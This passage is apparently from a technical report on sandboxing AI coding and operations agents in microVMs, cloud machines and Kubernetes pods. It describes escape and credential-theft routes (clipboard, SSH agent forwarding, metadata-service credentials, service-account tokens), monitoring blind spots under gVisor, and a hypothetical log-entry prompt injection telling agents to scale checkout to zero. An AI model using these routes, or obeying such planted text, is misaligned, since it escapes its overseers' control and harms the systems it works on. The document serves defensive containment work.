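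Firecracker has no shared folders. AWS began with code from the virtual machine monitor in Google's Chrome OS and deleted the part that shared files with the guest. Agache and colleagues say they chose to offer only virtual disks for security, because file systems are large and complex. Someone who runs a coding agent in Firecracker therefore has to send the project over the network or put it on a virtual disk.

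AWS also planned for a flaw in Firecracker itself. Each guest has its own Firecracker process, and a wrapper called the jailer confines that process before the guest starts. The jailer uses the same Linux features as a container to hide other files and processes, remove privileges and allow only 24 system calls, plus a short list of device-control requests. An attacker who broke out of the guest into Firecracker would still be confined to this sandbox. These limits are practical because Firecracker is one small program and AWS knows exactly what it needs.

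The specification sets a limit of 125 milliseconds for starting a guest. This covers the time from Firecracker receiving the start command to the guest launching its first program, as quoted in jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021). It does not include loading a large set of background services or installing the project's tools. Meeting the limit also requires a stripped-down guest kernel. In AWS's tests, Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer.

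The jvns.ca post describes a website where visitors open a virtual machine to solve a puzzle. Rented cloud machines took about a minute to start and QEMU took at least about 20 seconds, but Firecracker took less than one second. Much of a microVM's speed comes from starting less software inside it, so the choice of VMM can't explain the whole gap. When AWS gave QEMU and Firecracker the same minimal kernel, QEMU took only about twice as long to start.

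### Three forms of virtual machine

A developer can run the agent in a full desktop virtual machine or a microVM on a laptop, or in a cloud provider's virtual machine. All three give the agent its own kernel, but the developer looks after the host on a laptop, while the provider does so in the cloud.

| | Full VM on a laptop | MicroVM on a laptop | Provider's cloud VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Parallels, UTM | Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel | Claude Code cloud sessions, Codex cloud, E2B |
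| Who owns the host | The developer or employer | The developer or employer | The provider |
| Who patches the host and hypervisor | The developer or employer, using updates from the software's makers | The developer or employer, using updates from the software's makers | The provider |
| Who patches the guest | The developer | The product's maker supplies the base system; the developer updates anything added | The provider supplies the base system; the customer chooses what to add |
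| How the agent gets the project | A copy or a shared folder | Usually a shared folder | A clone or an upload |

A full virtual machine behaves like a second computer with its own desktop, so it suits an agent that has to operate graphical programs or test software on another operating system. Someone has to install that system, set up the tools and keep both up to date. Full desktop products also tend to offer shared folders and a shared clipboard, and the owner should turn off whichever the agent does not need. Docker argues that developers skip this kind of isolation because virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. OpenAI similarly rejected the Windows Sandbox, partly because a fresh desktop did not fit the way programmers work.

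### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs the agent in a microVM on the laptop and is designed to be as easy to start as the agent itself. Firecracker runs only on Linux, so Docker wrote its own VMM, which uses the virtualization features built into macOS, Windows and Linux. If Alice types `sbx run claude` in her project folder, the product creates a virtual machine and starts Claude Code inside it. This puts the whole runtime inside the boundary, unlike Claude Code's per-command sandbox. The virtual machine has its own Docker service, so the agent can build containers without access to the laptop's Docker control socket.

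By default, Alice's project folder appears in the guest at the same path, and the agent's changes appear on her laptop immediately. Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the agent works on a private copy of her repository and Alice fetches the commits she wants. In this mode, the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including passwords in files that Git ignores. A third option gives the guest no project folder.

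Docker's technical documentation describes several paths from a sandbox to the host, although its announcement says there is "no path back to the host". A program in the guest can write text to the laptop's clipboard. It can also use Alice's SSH agent, the background program that holds her SSH keys, to sign in to another computer, but it cannot copy the keys. Both features are on by default. Local MCP servers that Alice registers with Docker's gateway run on the laptop, outside the virtual machine. The agent can use all three paths without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor.

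Docker's *Architecture* acknowledges that each sandbox uses more resources because it needs a virtual machine and a Docker service. This is more accurate than the announcement's claim that there is "no tradeoff" between isolation and convenience. Sandboxes also do not share downloaded container images, so ten sandboxes may store ten copies. A post on Docker's own blog warns readers not to apply Firecracker's published start-up time and memory use to Docker Sandboxes. Firecracker's security properties should not be assumed to apply either, because Docker's VMM is different software and by default shares a folder, which AWS deliberately prevented in Firecracker.

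### SideKernel and its two boundaries

SideKernel is a smaller product for Macs, and Prasakis describes its design in detail. When Alice types `sidekernel` in her project folder, a program written with Apple's Virtualization framework creates a new microVM. The guest runs Ubuntu's ordinary tools on a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers, a project better known for isolating Kubernetes pods. SideKernel checks the kernel and the Ubuntu tools against fixed fingerprints to detect any substitution. Because the kernel version is fixed, Alice gets security fixes for it only when SideKernel's developer adopts them.

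A small helper program runs first in the guest. It attaches Alice's project as a shared folder and opens a virtual socket to the Mac to carry the text of her terminal session. Alice then starts Claude Code in the guest. Claude Code sends its requests to the model through a credential proxy on the Mac, which adds her login so that the agent does not need to hold it.

Prasakis divides the security of this arrangement into a south boundary between the sandbox and the host, and a north boundary between the sandbox and every other machine.

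The south boundary protects the Mac's programs and any files that Alice has not shared. The separate kernel provides most of its protection at this boundary, but SideKernel opens several routes across it for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder. If a program in the guest starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available at the same port number on the Mac. This is useful for previewing a website, but a hostile agent could use it to present a malicious service to the Mac, a risk Prasakis accepts. To access files outside the project, the agent has to send a request that Alice must approve on the Mac, where the agent can't click the button for her.

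The north boundary stops the agent from sending Alice's files to a stranger and from attacking other computers. A separate kernel does almost nothing to enforce this boundary. SideKernel has one switch that blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's model service. An agent can turn the block on from inside the guest, but turning it off requires Alice's approval. SideKernel does not yet let her allow only selected sites, so if the agent needs to download one package, she has to give it access to the entire internet. Docker Sandboxes can allow individual sites and show which ones the agent has contacted.

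The evidence that SideKernel protects the Mac comes from its design rather than from testing. Prasakis notes that nobody has formally reviewed the security of its code, which one developer wrote with help from Claude. Apple maintains the framework that separates the guest from the host, but the helper, the port forwarding and the credential proxy are SideKernel's own code.

SideKernel also can't run Mac applications, because the guest is a Linux machine. Alice would need a different arrangement to have an agent test macOS software.

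### Cloud virtual machines

Moving the agent to a provider's machine protects the laptop in a simpler way, because most of Alice's files are not on the host. If the agent escaped from the guest, it would reach the provider's server. That could seriously harm the provider and its other customers, so the provider has a strong reason to keep the host patched and employs people to do it. Prasakis reports that E2B and Vercel Sandbox, which rent sandboxes to agent developers, both use Firecracker.

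In a Claude Code cloud session, Claude Code clones Alice's repository from GitHub into a virtual machine that Anthropic runs. When the work is done, Claude Code pushes a branch for her to review. Anthropic keeps her GitHub login on its own servers, where a proxy adds it to approved requests. OpenAI likewise runs the machines for the cloud version of Codex, so it is responsible for the host there.

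The clone contains only what Alice has pushed to GitHub. If she starts a session from a repository with no remote copy, Claude Code uploads the repository from her laptop, normally with the history of every branch and her uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys, but on Windows without WSL it uploads them. On every system, the history may still contain a key that someone committed and later deleted.

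An agent that runs in the cloud can still have access to files on the user's laptop. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, now runs in the cloud by default, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that a session can request files from the user's computer through the Claude desktop app. The app limits these requests to folders the user has connected. An older local form of Cowork runs generated code in a virtual machine on the user's computer but keeps the agent runtime outside it. Permission rules control the runtime's access to files, as they do for Claude Code's built-in file tools.

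An organization can also run Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own machines. Anthropic then makes the organization responsible for isolation, network limits and Git credentials. Users can still start a session from a browser, but the provider no longer patches the host.

### Instance roles and the metadata service

Software on a virtual machine rented directly from a cloud provider often needs other cloud services, such as file storage or a database. The owner can attach an identity with a set of permissions to the machine, which AWS calls an instance role. Programs on the machine can then use those services without a stored password. This creates a risk that a laptop does not have, because an AI agent running on the machine can use the same permissions.

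A program gets temporary credentials for the role by sending a web request to the metadata service, which provides each machine with information about itself. On AWS and several other clouds, the service's address is 169.254.169.254. By default, a script that an agent has just written can get the same credentials as the program the owner intended them for.

Suppose Alice's company runs an agent on a rented virtual machine whose role can read every customer file in the company's storage. Code the agent generates can obtain the role's credentials and read those files without breaking out of the virtual machine, because the company gave the machine that access. If the agent can also reach the internet, it could send the credentials elsewhere, and they might work there until they expire.

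The safest option is to attach no role to a machine that runs generated code. If the agent needs one cloud service, the owner can create a role for that task alone instead of reusing an existing server's role. Owners can also turn off the AWS metadata service for a machine if nothing on it depends on the service.

AWS's newer version of the service, IMDSv2, requires a program to request a token before it can ask for credentials. This helps when an outsider tricks a web server into fetching an address, since the server will usually make only a simple request. It does not stop an agent with a shell, which can make both requests. The owner can also limit how many network hops the token may travel. A limit of one usually keeps the token from containers that have their own network, but not from programs running directly on the machine.

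A firewall inside the guest can allow only certain accounts to contact the service. That works only while the agent lacks administrator rights, because an administrator can remove the rule. It is better to block access from outside the guest. Anthropic does this for Cowork's cloud sessions, which cannot reach metadata addresses or private networks. A company that runs microVMs on a rented server can likewise configure the server to drop the microVMs' requests to the metadata address.

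### Disposal and snapshots

Owners have to delete their virtual machines themselves, although supporters often describe the machines as disposable. Docker calls its sandboxes "disposable by design" in its announcement, but according to its documentation, a local sandbox keeps its packages, containers and agent history until the user deletes it with `sbx rm`. If a malicious package gets into the sandbox on Monday and Alice only stops the agent, the package will still be there when she resumes work on Tuesday.

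Products differ widely in how long they keep a sandbox or virtual machine by default. Cowork creates a sandbox for each cloud session and destroys it when the session ends. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* gives a default limit of one hour, after which the service deletes the sandbox, or only stops it if it supports resuming. Lambda keeps a machine for at most 12 hours and reuses it for the same customer's program, so data can persist from one request to the next. Each SideKernel session gets a new virtual machine, but Alice can type `save` to carry her installed packages and settings into later sessions. If she saves after the agent has installed something malicious, it will be in every later session too.

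Deleting a virtual machine also does not undo changes to a shared folder or recall data that the agent has sent out.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that the owner can restore later. The owner can set up the tools once, take a snapshot before the agent reads anything untrusted, and restore it for every new task, so that each task starts on a clean machine. Some snapshots contain only the disk. According to mohakchugh.is-a.dev, a Firecracker snapshot also records all of the guest's memory and the state of the processor and devices, so the owner can restore a machine in under five milliseconds and have it continue from the exact point where it stopped.

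The copy of memory needs protection because it may contain passwords the guest was using, even if nobody wrote them to disk. Two machines restored from the same snapshot also start with identical memory. If a program had already chosen a session key that should be unique, both machines will have it unless the software creates a new one. It is therefore best to take the snapshot before any user signs in, and to replace it regularly so that restoring it doesn't bring back unpatched software.

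### Extra controls for a virtual machine

The most important addition is a network limit outside the guest, where the agent cannot change it. Docker Sandboxes send outbound connections through a proxy on the laptop, and Anthropic does the equivalent on its own servers for Cowork's cloud sessions. The University of Cambridge's team starts each Docker sandbox with access to common development sites and keeps a file next to the code that lists any others the project needs, so colleagues can question a new address before they accept the change.

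Alice should share at most one project folder, and a private clone is better if the agent does not need to edit the original. With Docker Sandboxes, turning off SSH agent forwarding keeps the AI agent from signing in to other computers as Alice. She should check clipboard text before pasting it into a terminal on the laptop.

Restricting the agent inside the guest is still worthwhile. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code's command sandbox within the virtual machine, where the sandbox can keep generated code away from the runtime's own files and settings. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start under the administrator account when permission prompts are turned off, so the guest needs an ordinary account for these sessions.

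An agent stuck in a loop can fill a disk or slow down everything else on the host, even if it never escapes its virtual machine. The owner should therefore limit the guest's processor time, memory and storage. Firecracker can also cap each guest's disk and network rates. AWS enforces these caps on the host because it does not trust software in the guest to enforce them.

The isolation that protects a laptop from an agent also prevents the laptop's security software from monitoring that agent. Anthropic warns administrators that such software cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. A company that relies on this software to detect attacks should record the agent's commands and connections and store the records outside the virtual machine. The agent cannot erase them there, and they will still be available for an investigation after the machine is deleted.

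## The case for pods in a Kubernetes cluster

An engineer can set up a network limit, a memory cap and an external log for one virtual machine in an afternoon. A company may need the same controls for thousands of agent sessions a day, many of them started by people who have never configured a virtual machine. Supporters of Kubernetes point out that many companies already use it to apply such controls to their other software. A cluster gives each program an identity, restricts which network connections it may open, limits its memory and can log its requests to change the cluster. These controls all run outside the program, so the program cannot switch them off.

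Podala Narasimha therefore treats the agent as an untrusted tenant. Companies have long used clusters to host teams or customers who do not trust each other, and the same techniques suit an agent, whose next action depends on whatever text it last read.

Kubernetes also takes the decision about isolation away from the individual user. On her laptop, Alice chooses whether to turn on the sandbox. In a cluster, the platform team (the engineers who run it) can write a rule that makes the cluster refuse any agent without the required isolation. Janet Kuo of Google, who leads SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group for running applications, argued on a panel that platforms should supply the right isolation because they cannot rely on users to know how to secure an agent. Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's online magazine, reported on the panel in April 2026.

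Clusters also create and delete pods routinely, so each session can start in a new pod. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) describes businesses that need up to tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

However, a pod with default settings isolates hostile code poorly, so the case for Kubernetes depends on controls that someone has to turn on.

### What an ordinary pod isolates

A user or another program starts an agent by sending a description of the pod to the API server, the cluster's control interface. The description names a container image (a package of programs and files) and lists any special settings. The API server checks who sent the request and whether they have permission, then stores the description. Kubernetes picks a node with enough spare capacity, and software on that node starts the containers.

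The node's kernel gives each container a private view of files and processes, and gives each pod its own network address. Code in Alice's agent pod therefore cannot read the files of another pod on the same node or stop its programs. Containers in the same pod are less isolated from each other, so a credential proxy is safer in its own pod than in a second container in the agent's pod.

AWS's *agent sandbox*, a guide to running agents on Amazon's Kubernetes service, warns that a standard container does not protect against attacks on the node's shared kernel, or against escapes from cgroups, the kernel feature that enforces resource limits. An attacker who took over the node could get into every pod on it and use the pods' credentials. A similar escape on a laptop would mainly harm Alice, but on a busy node it could harm several other teams, so it makes sense to reserve separate nodes for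 agents.

### What a pod can reach by default

By default, Kubernetes does not restrict a pod's connections to other pods or to the internet. A database that accepts any connection from inside the cluster will accept one from a script that an agent has just written.

The pod can usually reach the API server too, and by default it has credentials to log in. Programs in a cluster identify themselves with service accounts. Each namespace has one called `default`, and a pod uses it unless its description names another. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named division of the cluster, such as one team's area, and is unrelated to the kernel namespaces that hide files from a container.) Kubernetes puts a token for the account, which works as a temporary password, in a file in each container. Any program in the container can read the file and make requests as that account.

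The account's role determines what those requests can do. A new service account can do very little, but if someone gives the `default` account more permissions to get one program working, every other pod that uses the account gets them too. Generated code in Alice's pod can then use those permissions without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. If the role allows reading secrets, the code can request the passwords stored in that namespace from the API server. If the role allows creating pods, the code can request a new pod with access to the node's disk, and Kubernetes will create it unless another rule forbids it.

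A node is often a rented virtual machine with its own instance role. Unless the operator blocks access to the metadata service, a pod may be able to get the node's cloud credentials from it.

### What each control removes

Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false stops Kubernetes from automatically giving a pod a token for the API server. Without a token, the pod may still be able to connect to the server, but only anonymously. Podala Narasimha recommends this setting for every pod that does not use the API server, especially those that run generated code. A pod's description can still request a token explicitly, so the sample policy in Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* also forbids that. If the agent runtime needs a cloud service, the operator can give it its own cloud identity with short-lived credentials, so the runtime needs neither the node's role nor a stored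 key.

Some agents do need a login, and narrow roles limit what they can do with it. A role lists the actions an account may take on each type of object, either in one namespace or across the cluster. Podala Narasimha gives agents read-only roles in single namespaces. Even these roles exclude access to secrets and role definitions, and permission to run commands in other pods or issue new tokens, since an agent could use any of these to gain more access.

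The Pod Security Standards remove access to the node's files, devices and processes. The strictest of the three levels, "restricted", rejects a pod that requests full privileges, the node's network, a view of the node's processes or any of the node's folders. The ban on folders matters because one of them may contain the control socket of the node's container service, which is as dangerous to attach to a pod as Docker's socket is to attach to a container on a laptop. An administrator turns the standard on by labelling the namespace. Without that label, a namespace normally accepts all of these requests.

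An admission policy can require a separate kernel and forbid a token, which the standards do not do. The API server applies the policy after checking the sender's permissions and before storing the object. The Kubernetes sample policy rejects any agent sandbox that does not use gVisor, which provides a separate kernel. It also rejects sandboxes that have a token or lack limits on processor time and memory, and it repeats many of the restricted standard's rules. It checks every container in the pod, including those that run briefly before the main program, because someone might otherwise hide a privileged container among them.

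The project's automated tests submit 17 unsafe descriptions to a real API server, which rejects them all. But the policy covers only "Sandbox" objects, so a user who is allowed to create plain pods can bypass it. The namespace therefore still needs the restricted standard, and its users need narrow roles too.

A default-deny network policy stops the agent from connecting to other pods, the internet and the API server. The administrator blocks all traffic into and out of the agents' namespace, then permits the few connections the agents need. The cluster's network software enforces the policy outside the pod, where the agent cannot change it. Some network software does not support these policies, but Kubernetes accepts them even when they will have no effect. An administrator should therefore test the policy by trying a forbidden connection from inside a pod.

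The administrator should also check whether pods can reach the metadata address. On some clusters, a pod with its own network can reach it, depending on the hop limit and the provider's settings, even though the sample policy's documentation says that keeping a pod off the node's network effectively blocks the metadata service.

Name-based egress rules limit a pod's internet access to a few approved services. An ordinary network policy lists IP addresses, but a model provider's addresses change. Cilium, a widely used network add-on, finds the addresses that currently belong to an approved domain name and allows only those. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent pod can reach the name-lookup service, an internal gateway and one model endpoint. Pods that run generated code normally get no outside access. As with any allowlist, an approved destination can still receive data that it should not.

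Resource limits stop an agent from using up the resources that other pods on the same machine need. The kernel slows a container that reaches its processor limit and kills a process in a container that exceeds its memory limit. If a pod uses too much disk space, Kubernetes removes it. A quota on the namespace caps the total for all its pods, so an agent cannot get around its limit by launching hundreds of them. Kubernetes does not count model tokens or money, so Podala Narasimha adds separate budgets for those.

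### Giving a pod its own kernel

Even with all these controls, an ordinary pod sends its system calls directly to the node's kernel. gVisor and Kata Containers each put another kernel between the pod's processes and the node's kernel.

gVisor, which Google created, is a second kernel that runs in user space, where ordinary programs run. Suppose a generated script opens a file. gVisor intercepts the system call, and its own kernel, called Sentry, handles it. Sentry keeps track of the script's files, memory and connections in its own code and makes a narrower set of requests to the node's kernel when it needs real data or hardware. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, it handles most system calls itself. The script can therefore seldom trigger a flaw in an obscure part of the node's kernel, because its call never gets there. An attacker would usually have to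 break Sentry first.

gVisor needs no special processor features, so it runs on ordinary rented nodes. However, programs that make many system calls run more slowly under it, and some do not work because Sentry does not reproduce all of Linux. AWS also reports a delay of 60 to 90 seconds for the first gVisor pod on each node.

For each new pod, Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and a helper program inside it starts the containers. This provides the same kind of isolation as the microVMs on a laptop. Containers in the same pod still share a kernel, but it is the virtual machine's kernel rather than the node's.

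Kata needs the processor's virtualization features, and many rented nodes are virtual machines that cannot run other virtual machines. AWS left Kata out of its guide's setup for this reason. The guide also says that Kata with Firecracker protects against hardware side channels such as Spectre, a stronger claim than AWS's paper on Firecracker supports.

The panel Superuser reported on favored Kata, which is unsurprising, since one speaker founded the project and another, Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA, sits on its architecture committee. The speakers differed over which agents need it. Kuo thought an agent that only summarizes text may be fine in a standard container, while one that runs commands or generated code needs stricter isolation. Kaiser would isolate everything a company does not completely trust, because even a summarizing agent can read hidden instructions or load a compromised component.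 Kuo's approach saves resources, but a summarizing agent needs stricter isolation as soon as someone gives it a tool that runs commands.

A pod selects gVisor or Kata through a RuntimeClass. An administrator installs the software on some or all of the nodes and creates a RuntimeClass object that names this way of starting containers. Kubernetes' *Customizing containerd* uses the name `gvisor` in its example, and a pod's description needs only the line `runtimeClassName: gvisor` to select it.

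If the node cannot provide gVisor, the pod fails to start. This is safer than Claude Code's default on a laptop, where commands run unsandboxed if the sandbox is unavailable. But if someone leaves the line out, the pod normally starts as an ordinary container without any warning, so the sample admission policy requires the line.

### Agent Sandbox

Most programs in a cluster run as several identical copies. Any copy can handle any request, and if one fails, Kubernetes starts another. An agent session is a single program with its own files and history, and it may wait for hours between tasks. Operators can support such sessions with older Kubernetes objects by giving each one a one-pod group, a network name and a disk, but a post on the Kubernetes blog calls managing that at scale an "operational nightmare".

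SIG Apps launched Agent Sandbox in November 2025 to replace these arrangements. As of late November 2026, the installation instructions in Kubernetes' *Overview* use version 1.0.2, but the interface that operators write to is still in beta (`v1beta1`). Agent Sandbox needs Kubernetes 1.25 or later, and the project recommends 1.29 because administrators of older clusters can switch off some of its checks.

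The central object is the Sandbox, which represents one pod with a stable name and, optionally, storage that survives a restart. A controller (a program that acts on the descriptions in the API server) creates the pod and can pause it, resume it or delete it at a set time.

Three more objects help manage large numbers of sandboxes. A SandboxTemplate holds the configuration that many sandboxes share, including the image and security settings. A SandboxWarmPool uses the template to start sandboxes before anyone needs them. A SandboxClaim requests a sandbox from the pool. When Alice opens a session, her company's agent service submits a claim, the controller assigns it a waiting sandbox, and the pool starts a replacement. The service needs permission only to make claims, so the platform team can keep control of the template and its security settings.

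Despite its name, Agent Sandbox creates and manages pods but leaves isolation to the runtime that the RuntimeClass selects, such as gVisor or Kata. The first example in its documentation specifies a name and an image but no RuntimeClass, so on most clusters it would produce an ordinary container that shares the node's kernel.

Persistent storage also means a sandbox isn't always fresh. Podala Narasimha recommends a temporary sandbox for each session, since one that serves several users could carry data or planted instructions from one user to the next. Google went further in its launch post and called for a separate sandbox for each tool call. That could work for a calculation, but a coding agent usually needs the files its previous command changed, so one sandbox per session is more realistic.

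An agent and the code it writes can run in separate pods. In EKS Workshop's *Secure AI Agent Execution*, a training course for Amazon's Kubernetes service, students run coding agents such as Claude Code as ordinary workloads, while the code the model writes runs in microVMs without network access. The agents send requests to the model through a gateway that holds the credentials, so they don't need to hold them themselves.

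### A hardened sandbox, line by line

Podala Narasimha gives a full specification for a sandbox that runs generated Python code. Its first lines describe a `Sandbox` object called `session-7f3a` in the `agent-sandboxes` namespace. No account in that namespace has a role. A label identifies the pod as an agent sandbox so that network and monitoring rules can apply to it. The specification uses an older version of the interface, `v1alpha1`, and anyone copying it for a current installation should change that to `v1beta1`.

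The `podTemplate` section describes the pod. Its first setting, `runtimeClassName: gvisor`, gives the generated code a separate kernel. On Azure, the value would be `kata-vm-isolation`. The second setting, `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, stops Kubernetes from automatically giving the pod a token for the API server.

Two settings then apply to every container in the pod. `runAsNonRoot: true` prevents any container from starting as root, the Linux administrator account. `seccompProfile` is set to `RuntimeDefault`, which turns on the standard filter for system calls.

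The sandbox has one container. The `image` line identifies a Python image in the company's registry by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents. If someone later puts a different image in the registry under the same name, Kubernetes will not use it for this sandbox.

`allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops a program from gaining more rights than the program that started it, for instance by running a tool that switches to root. `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` prevents changes to the programs and libraries in the image. Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, and `drop: ["ALL"]` removes them all.

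The `limits` line allows one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. The last lines create an empty folder of up to 512 MiB at `/workspace`, where the code can write. Kubernetes deletes the folder along with the pod.

These settings make the sandbox less convenient. The agent cannot install packages in the usual system folders, and with no outside network access it cannot download any. The company has to put the packages in the image beforehand or host them on an internal server.

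The specification doesn't restrict network access, so without a separate policy the generated code could probably reach the internet. The Agent Sandbox project's sample admission policy would reject this specification because it lacks two required lines that direct the pod to Google's gVisor nodes. Operators on other services need to remove that requirement from the policy.

### A design for agents that manage the cluster

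The sandbox is one part of Podala Narasimha's design for operations agents, which read alerts and logs and repair production software. These agents are harder to confine than coding agents because changing the cluster is part of their job. In this design, the agents' pods have no route to the API server. The agents send every action to a gateway. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for the cluster, and each server has its own service account.

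Suppose an alert reports errors in a shop's checkout program. A "planner" agent receives the alert and has a "reader" agent summarize the logs. The reader has read-only access, and the planner never handles the raw logs. If the planner proposes restarting the program, the gateway checks the chosen tool, the details of the request and the namespace affected. Because this is a production system, the gateway holds the request until an engineer approves it. The approval covers only that request and expires. A tool server then sends the change to the API server, which applies its own role and admission checks.

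An attacker who controls another program might write a log entry telling any agent that reads it to shut down checkout by reducing it to zero copies. The reader's summary should mark this as quoted text. If the planner proposes the change anyway, the gateway's policy blocks it. If the gateway is misconfigured, the admission policy can still block the change. A role alone could not block it, because permission to change the number of copies includes permission to set it to zero.

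The paper's sample admission policy applies only to service accounts in the agents' namespace, and the tool servers that send the changes are in a different one. Podala Narasimha's description of the components says that the policies should cover the tools' accounts, but an operator who copied only the sample would miss them.

The paper also suggests letting an agent act under the identity of the person who made the request, so that the agent cannot exceed that person's permissions. The API server would then pass the person's username to the admission policy, so a rule that matches the agent's account would not apply.

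The API server and the gateway can both record requests without relying on the agent to report them. On the Superuser panel, Kaiser warned that nobody can count on a sandboxed agent to log its own behaviour truthfully, and Kuo said the logging should be entirely outside the agent's environment.

Events inside a sandbox are harder to record. Podala Narasimha proposes using Tetragon, which watches activity in the node's kernel and can kill a process that opens a token file. But a program under gVisor or Kata makes most of its system calls to another kernel, so a monitor on the node may miss them. An operator who wants both sandboxing and monitoring needs a monitoring tool built to work with gVisor or Kata.

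The platform team can also stop an agent without its cooperation by revoking its accounts, cutting off its network and shutting down its pod. Podala Narasimha advises teams to combine these steps into a single action and rehearse it.

The paper reports no measured attack success rates, delays or costs. Its evaluation consists of four imagined incidents and Podala Narasimha's judgment of which controls address which threats. Narasimha proposes experiments that would provide better evidence, such as switching off the outer controls to see whether the next one prevents the harm by itself.

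### Idle sessions and recovery

Giving every session its own pod wastes memory. Ibryam (2026), in *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents*, writes that an interactive agent can be idle for up to 95% of its session, so a company may reserve memory for thousands of agents when only a handful are working. Starting pods only when an agent has work avoids this, but according to the Kubernetes blog it adds about a second of delay, which users notice.

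A warm pool removes most of that delay, though the waiting pods also use memory. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google's managed version can assign 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. These are Google's figures for its own service, and a company that runs Agent Sandbox itself may not match them. Google's version can also suspend idle pods and resume them in seconds.

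Google also started Agent Substrate, an open-source project that lets sessions take turns in the same pods. When an agent is waiting, Substrate saves its state and gives the pod to another session. The first agent can later continue in any free pod. Version 1.0 became generally available on Google's Kubernetes service in November 2026 (Bradstock, 2026, *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*).

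Substrate runs each agent in gVisor or a microVM. Kubernetes keeps sessions apart when each has its own pod, but when sessions use the same pod one after another, Substrate also has to remove every trace of one agent before the next starts and protect saved states that may contain secrets.

Restarting an agent in a fresh environment can also cause harm. *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run* (Fussell, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues customer refunds. If the agent fails partway through a case, Kubernetes can restore its environment, but neither Agent Sandbox nor Agent Substrate records which steps the agent had completed. The agent might then pay the same customer twice, so the company has to keep that record in another system.

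### Managed support on Google, Azure and Amazon

A managed Kubernetes service runs the control interface for its customers. If it also supplies gVisor, Kata or similar isolation software, the provider does much of the work of maintaining the isolation. A company that installs this software on its own nodes must also patch it.

In October 2026, Podala Narasimha called sandboxing the largest difference between the three main services: Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) and Amazon's Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Google had the most complete support, and Amazon had no managed option. In November, InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reported that AWS had launched a managed option, which customers select with the `runtimeClassName` line.

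AWS's *Agent Sandbox on EKS* also lists a built-in policy for limiting outbound traffic by domain name in EKS Auto Mode, where AWS manages the nodes. Podala Narasimha had written earlier that customers needed Cilium or a proxy to do this.

| | Google GKE | Azure AKS | Amazon EKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed separate kernel | gVisor or a microVM | Kata | Firecracker microVM |
| Agent Sandbox | Managed version | Customer installs the open-source version | Customer installs the open-source version |
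| Name-based egress | Built in, with Google's newer network software | Paid add-on based on Cilium | Built into Auto Mode; otherwise Cilium or a proxy |

Google's managed Agent Sandbox, generally available since May 2026, includes warm pools and blocks sandboxes' network traffic by default. Its egress rules can track up to 50 IP addresses for each approved domain name, which could be a problem for a service that uses many more.

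Azure's Kata option works only on nodes that run Microsoft's own version of Linux. Microsoft warns that its name-based filtering may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second from one pod, though few agents are likely to reach that. *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* (Kaiser, 2025) announced that Agent Sandbox supported Kata when there was still little documentation. The project has since published an example for Azure.

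Amazon's Nitro Sandboxes cannot give a pod direct access to a graphics processor, and they allow at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. AWS does not charge extra for them. But InfoQ notes that they halve the available compute on machines whose processor cores normally run two threads at once, so a busy cluster may still cost more. This reduction is probably meant to limit timing attacks, as in Lambda.

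In a keynote planned for November's KubeCon, the main Kubernetes conference, AWS (2026) argues that agent pods should have the virtual machine boundary that cloud companies already use for untrusted code. Agent Sandbox can in principle use Nitro Sandboxes, because the RuntimeClass determines which sandbox it uses, but its sample admission policy accepts only gVisor, so an operator would have to edit the policy.

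All three services can link a pod's service account to a cloud identity, so an agent needs no permanent cloud key. They store the link in different places, so different teams may control it. Podala Narasimha recommends giving the platform team sole control, because an agent that can edit its own namespace might otherwise use the link to give itself more cloud permissions.

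## The case against relying on any single boundary

Laptop sandboxes, virtual machines and pods can all fail because of a bug in their software or a mistake in their settings. Some security engineers therefore care less about which boundary is strongest. They assume that any boundary will eventually fail, and they design the rest of the system to limit the damage from a single failure.

Suppose Alice runs an agent in a virtual machine on her own laptop. If the agent escapes, it can reach her SSH keys, her cloud credentials and the office network. If she instead runs the same virtual machine on a spare computer that holds no keys, behind a separate firewall that permits only a few connections, an escaped agent can reach little beyond a nearly empty computer. The virtual machine is no stronger, but Alice's security depends on it much less.

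Security engineers call the use of several boundaries defence in depth. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) writes that the profession has struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years, and that the designers of modern ones, such as those in web browsers, expect them to fail eventually.

### Layers that fail separately

A second layer helps only if the flaw that breaks the first does not break it too. Suppose, for illustration, that two layers each fail in one attack out of a hundred. Both fail in one attack out of 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but in one out of a hundred, the same as with a single layer, if one flaw opens both. Even when the failures are unrelated, a persistent attacker can succeed more often than one time in 10,000, because it can keep attacking the first layer until it gets through and then start on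 the second.

Many setups have fewer independent boundaries than they seem to. When Claude Code confines a command with bubblewrap inside a dev container on a Linux laptop, the same kernel enforces both boundaries, so one kernel flaw could defeat both. In a Kubernetes cluster, software on the node often enforces the network policy, so an attacker who takes over the node may bypass both the container boundary and the policy. A firewall outside the node would still restrict the attacker's traffic.

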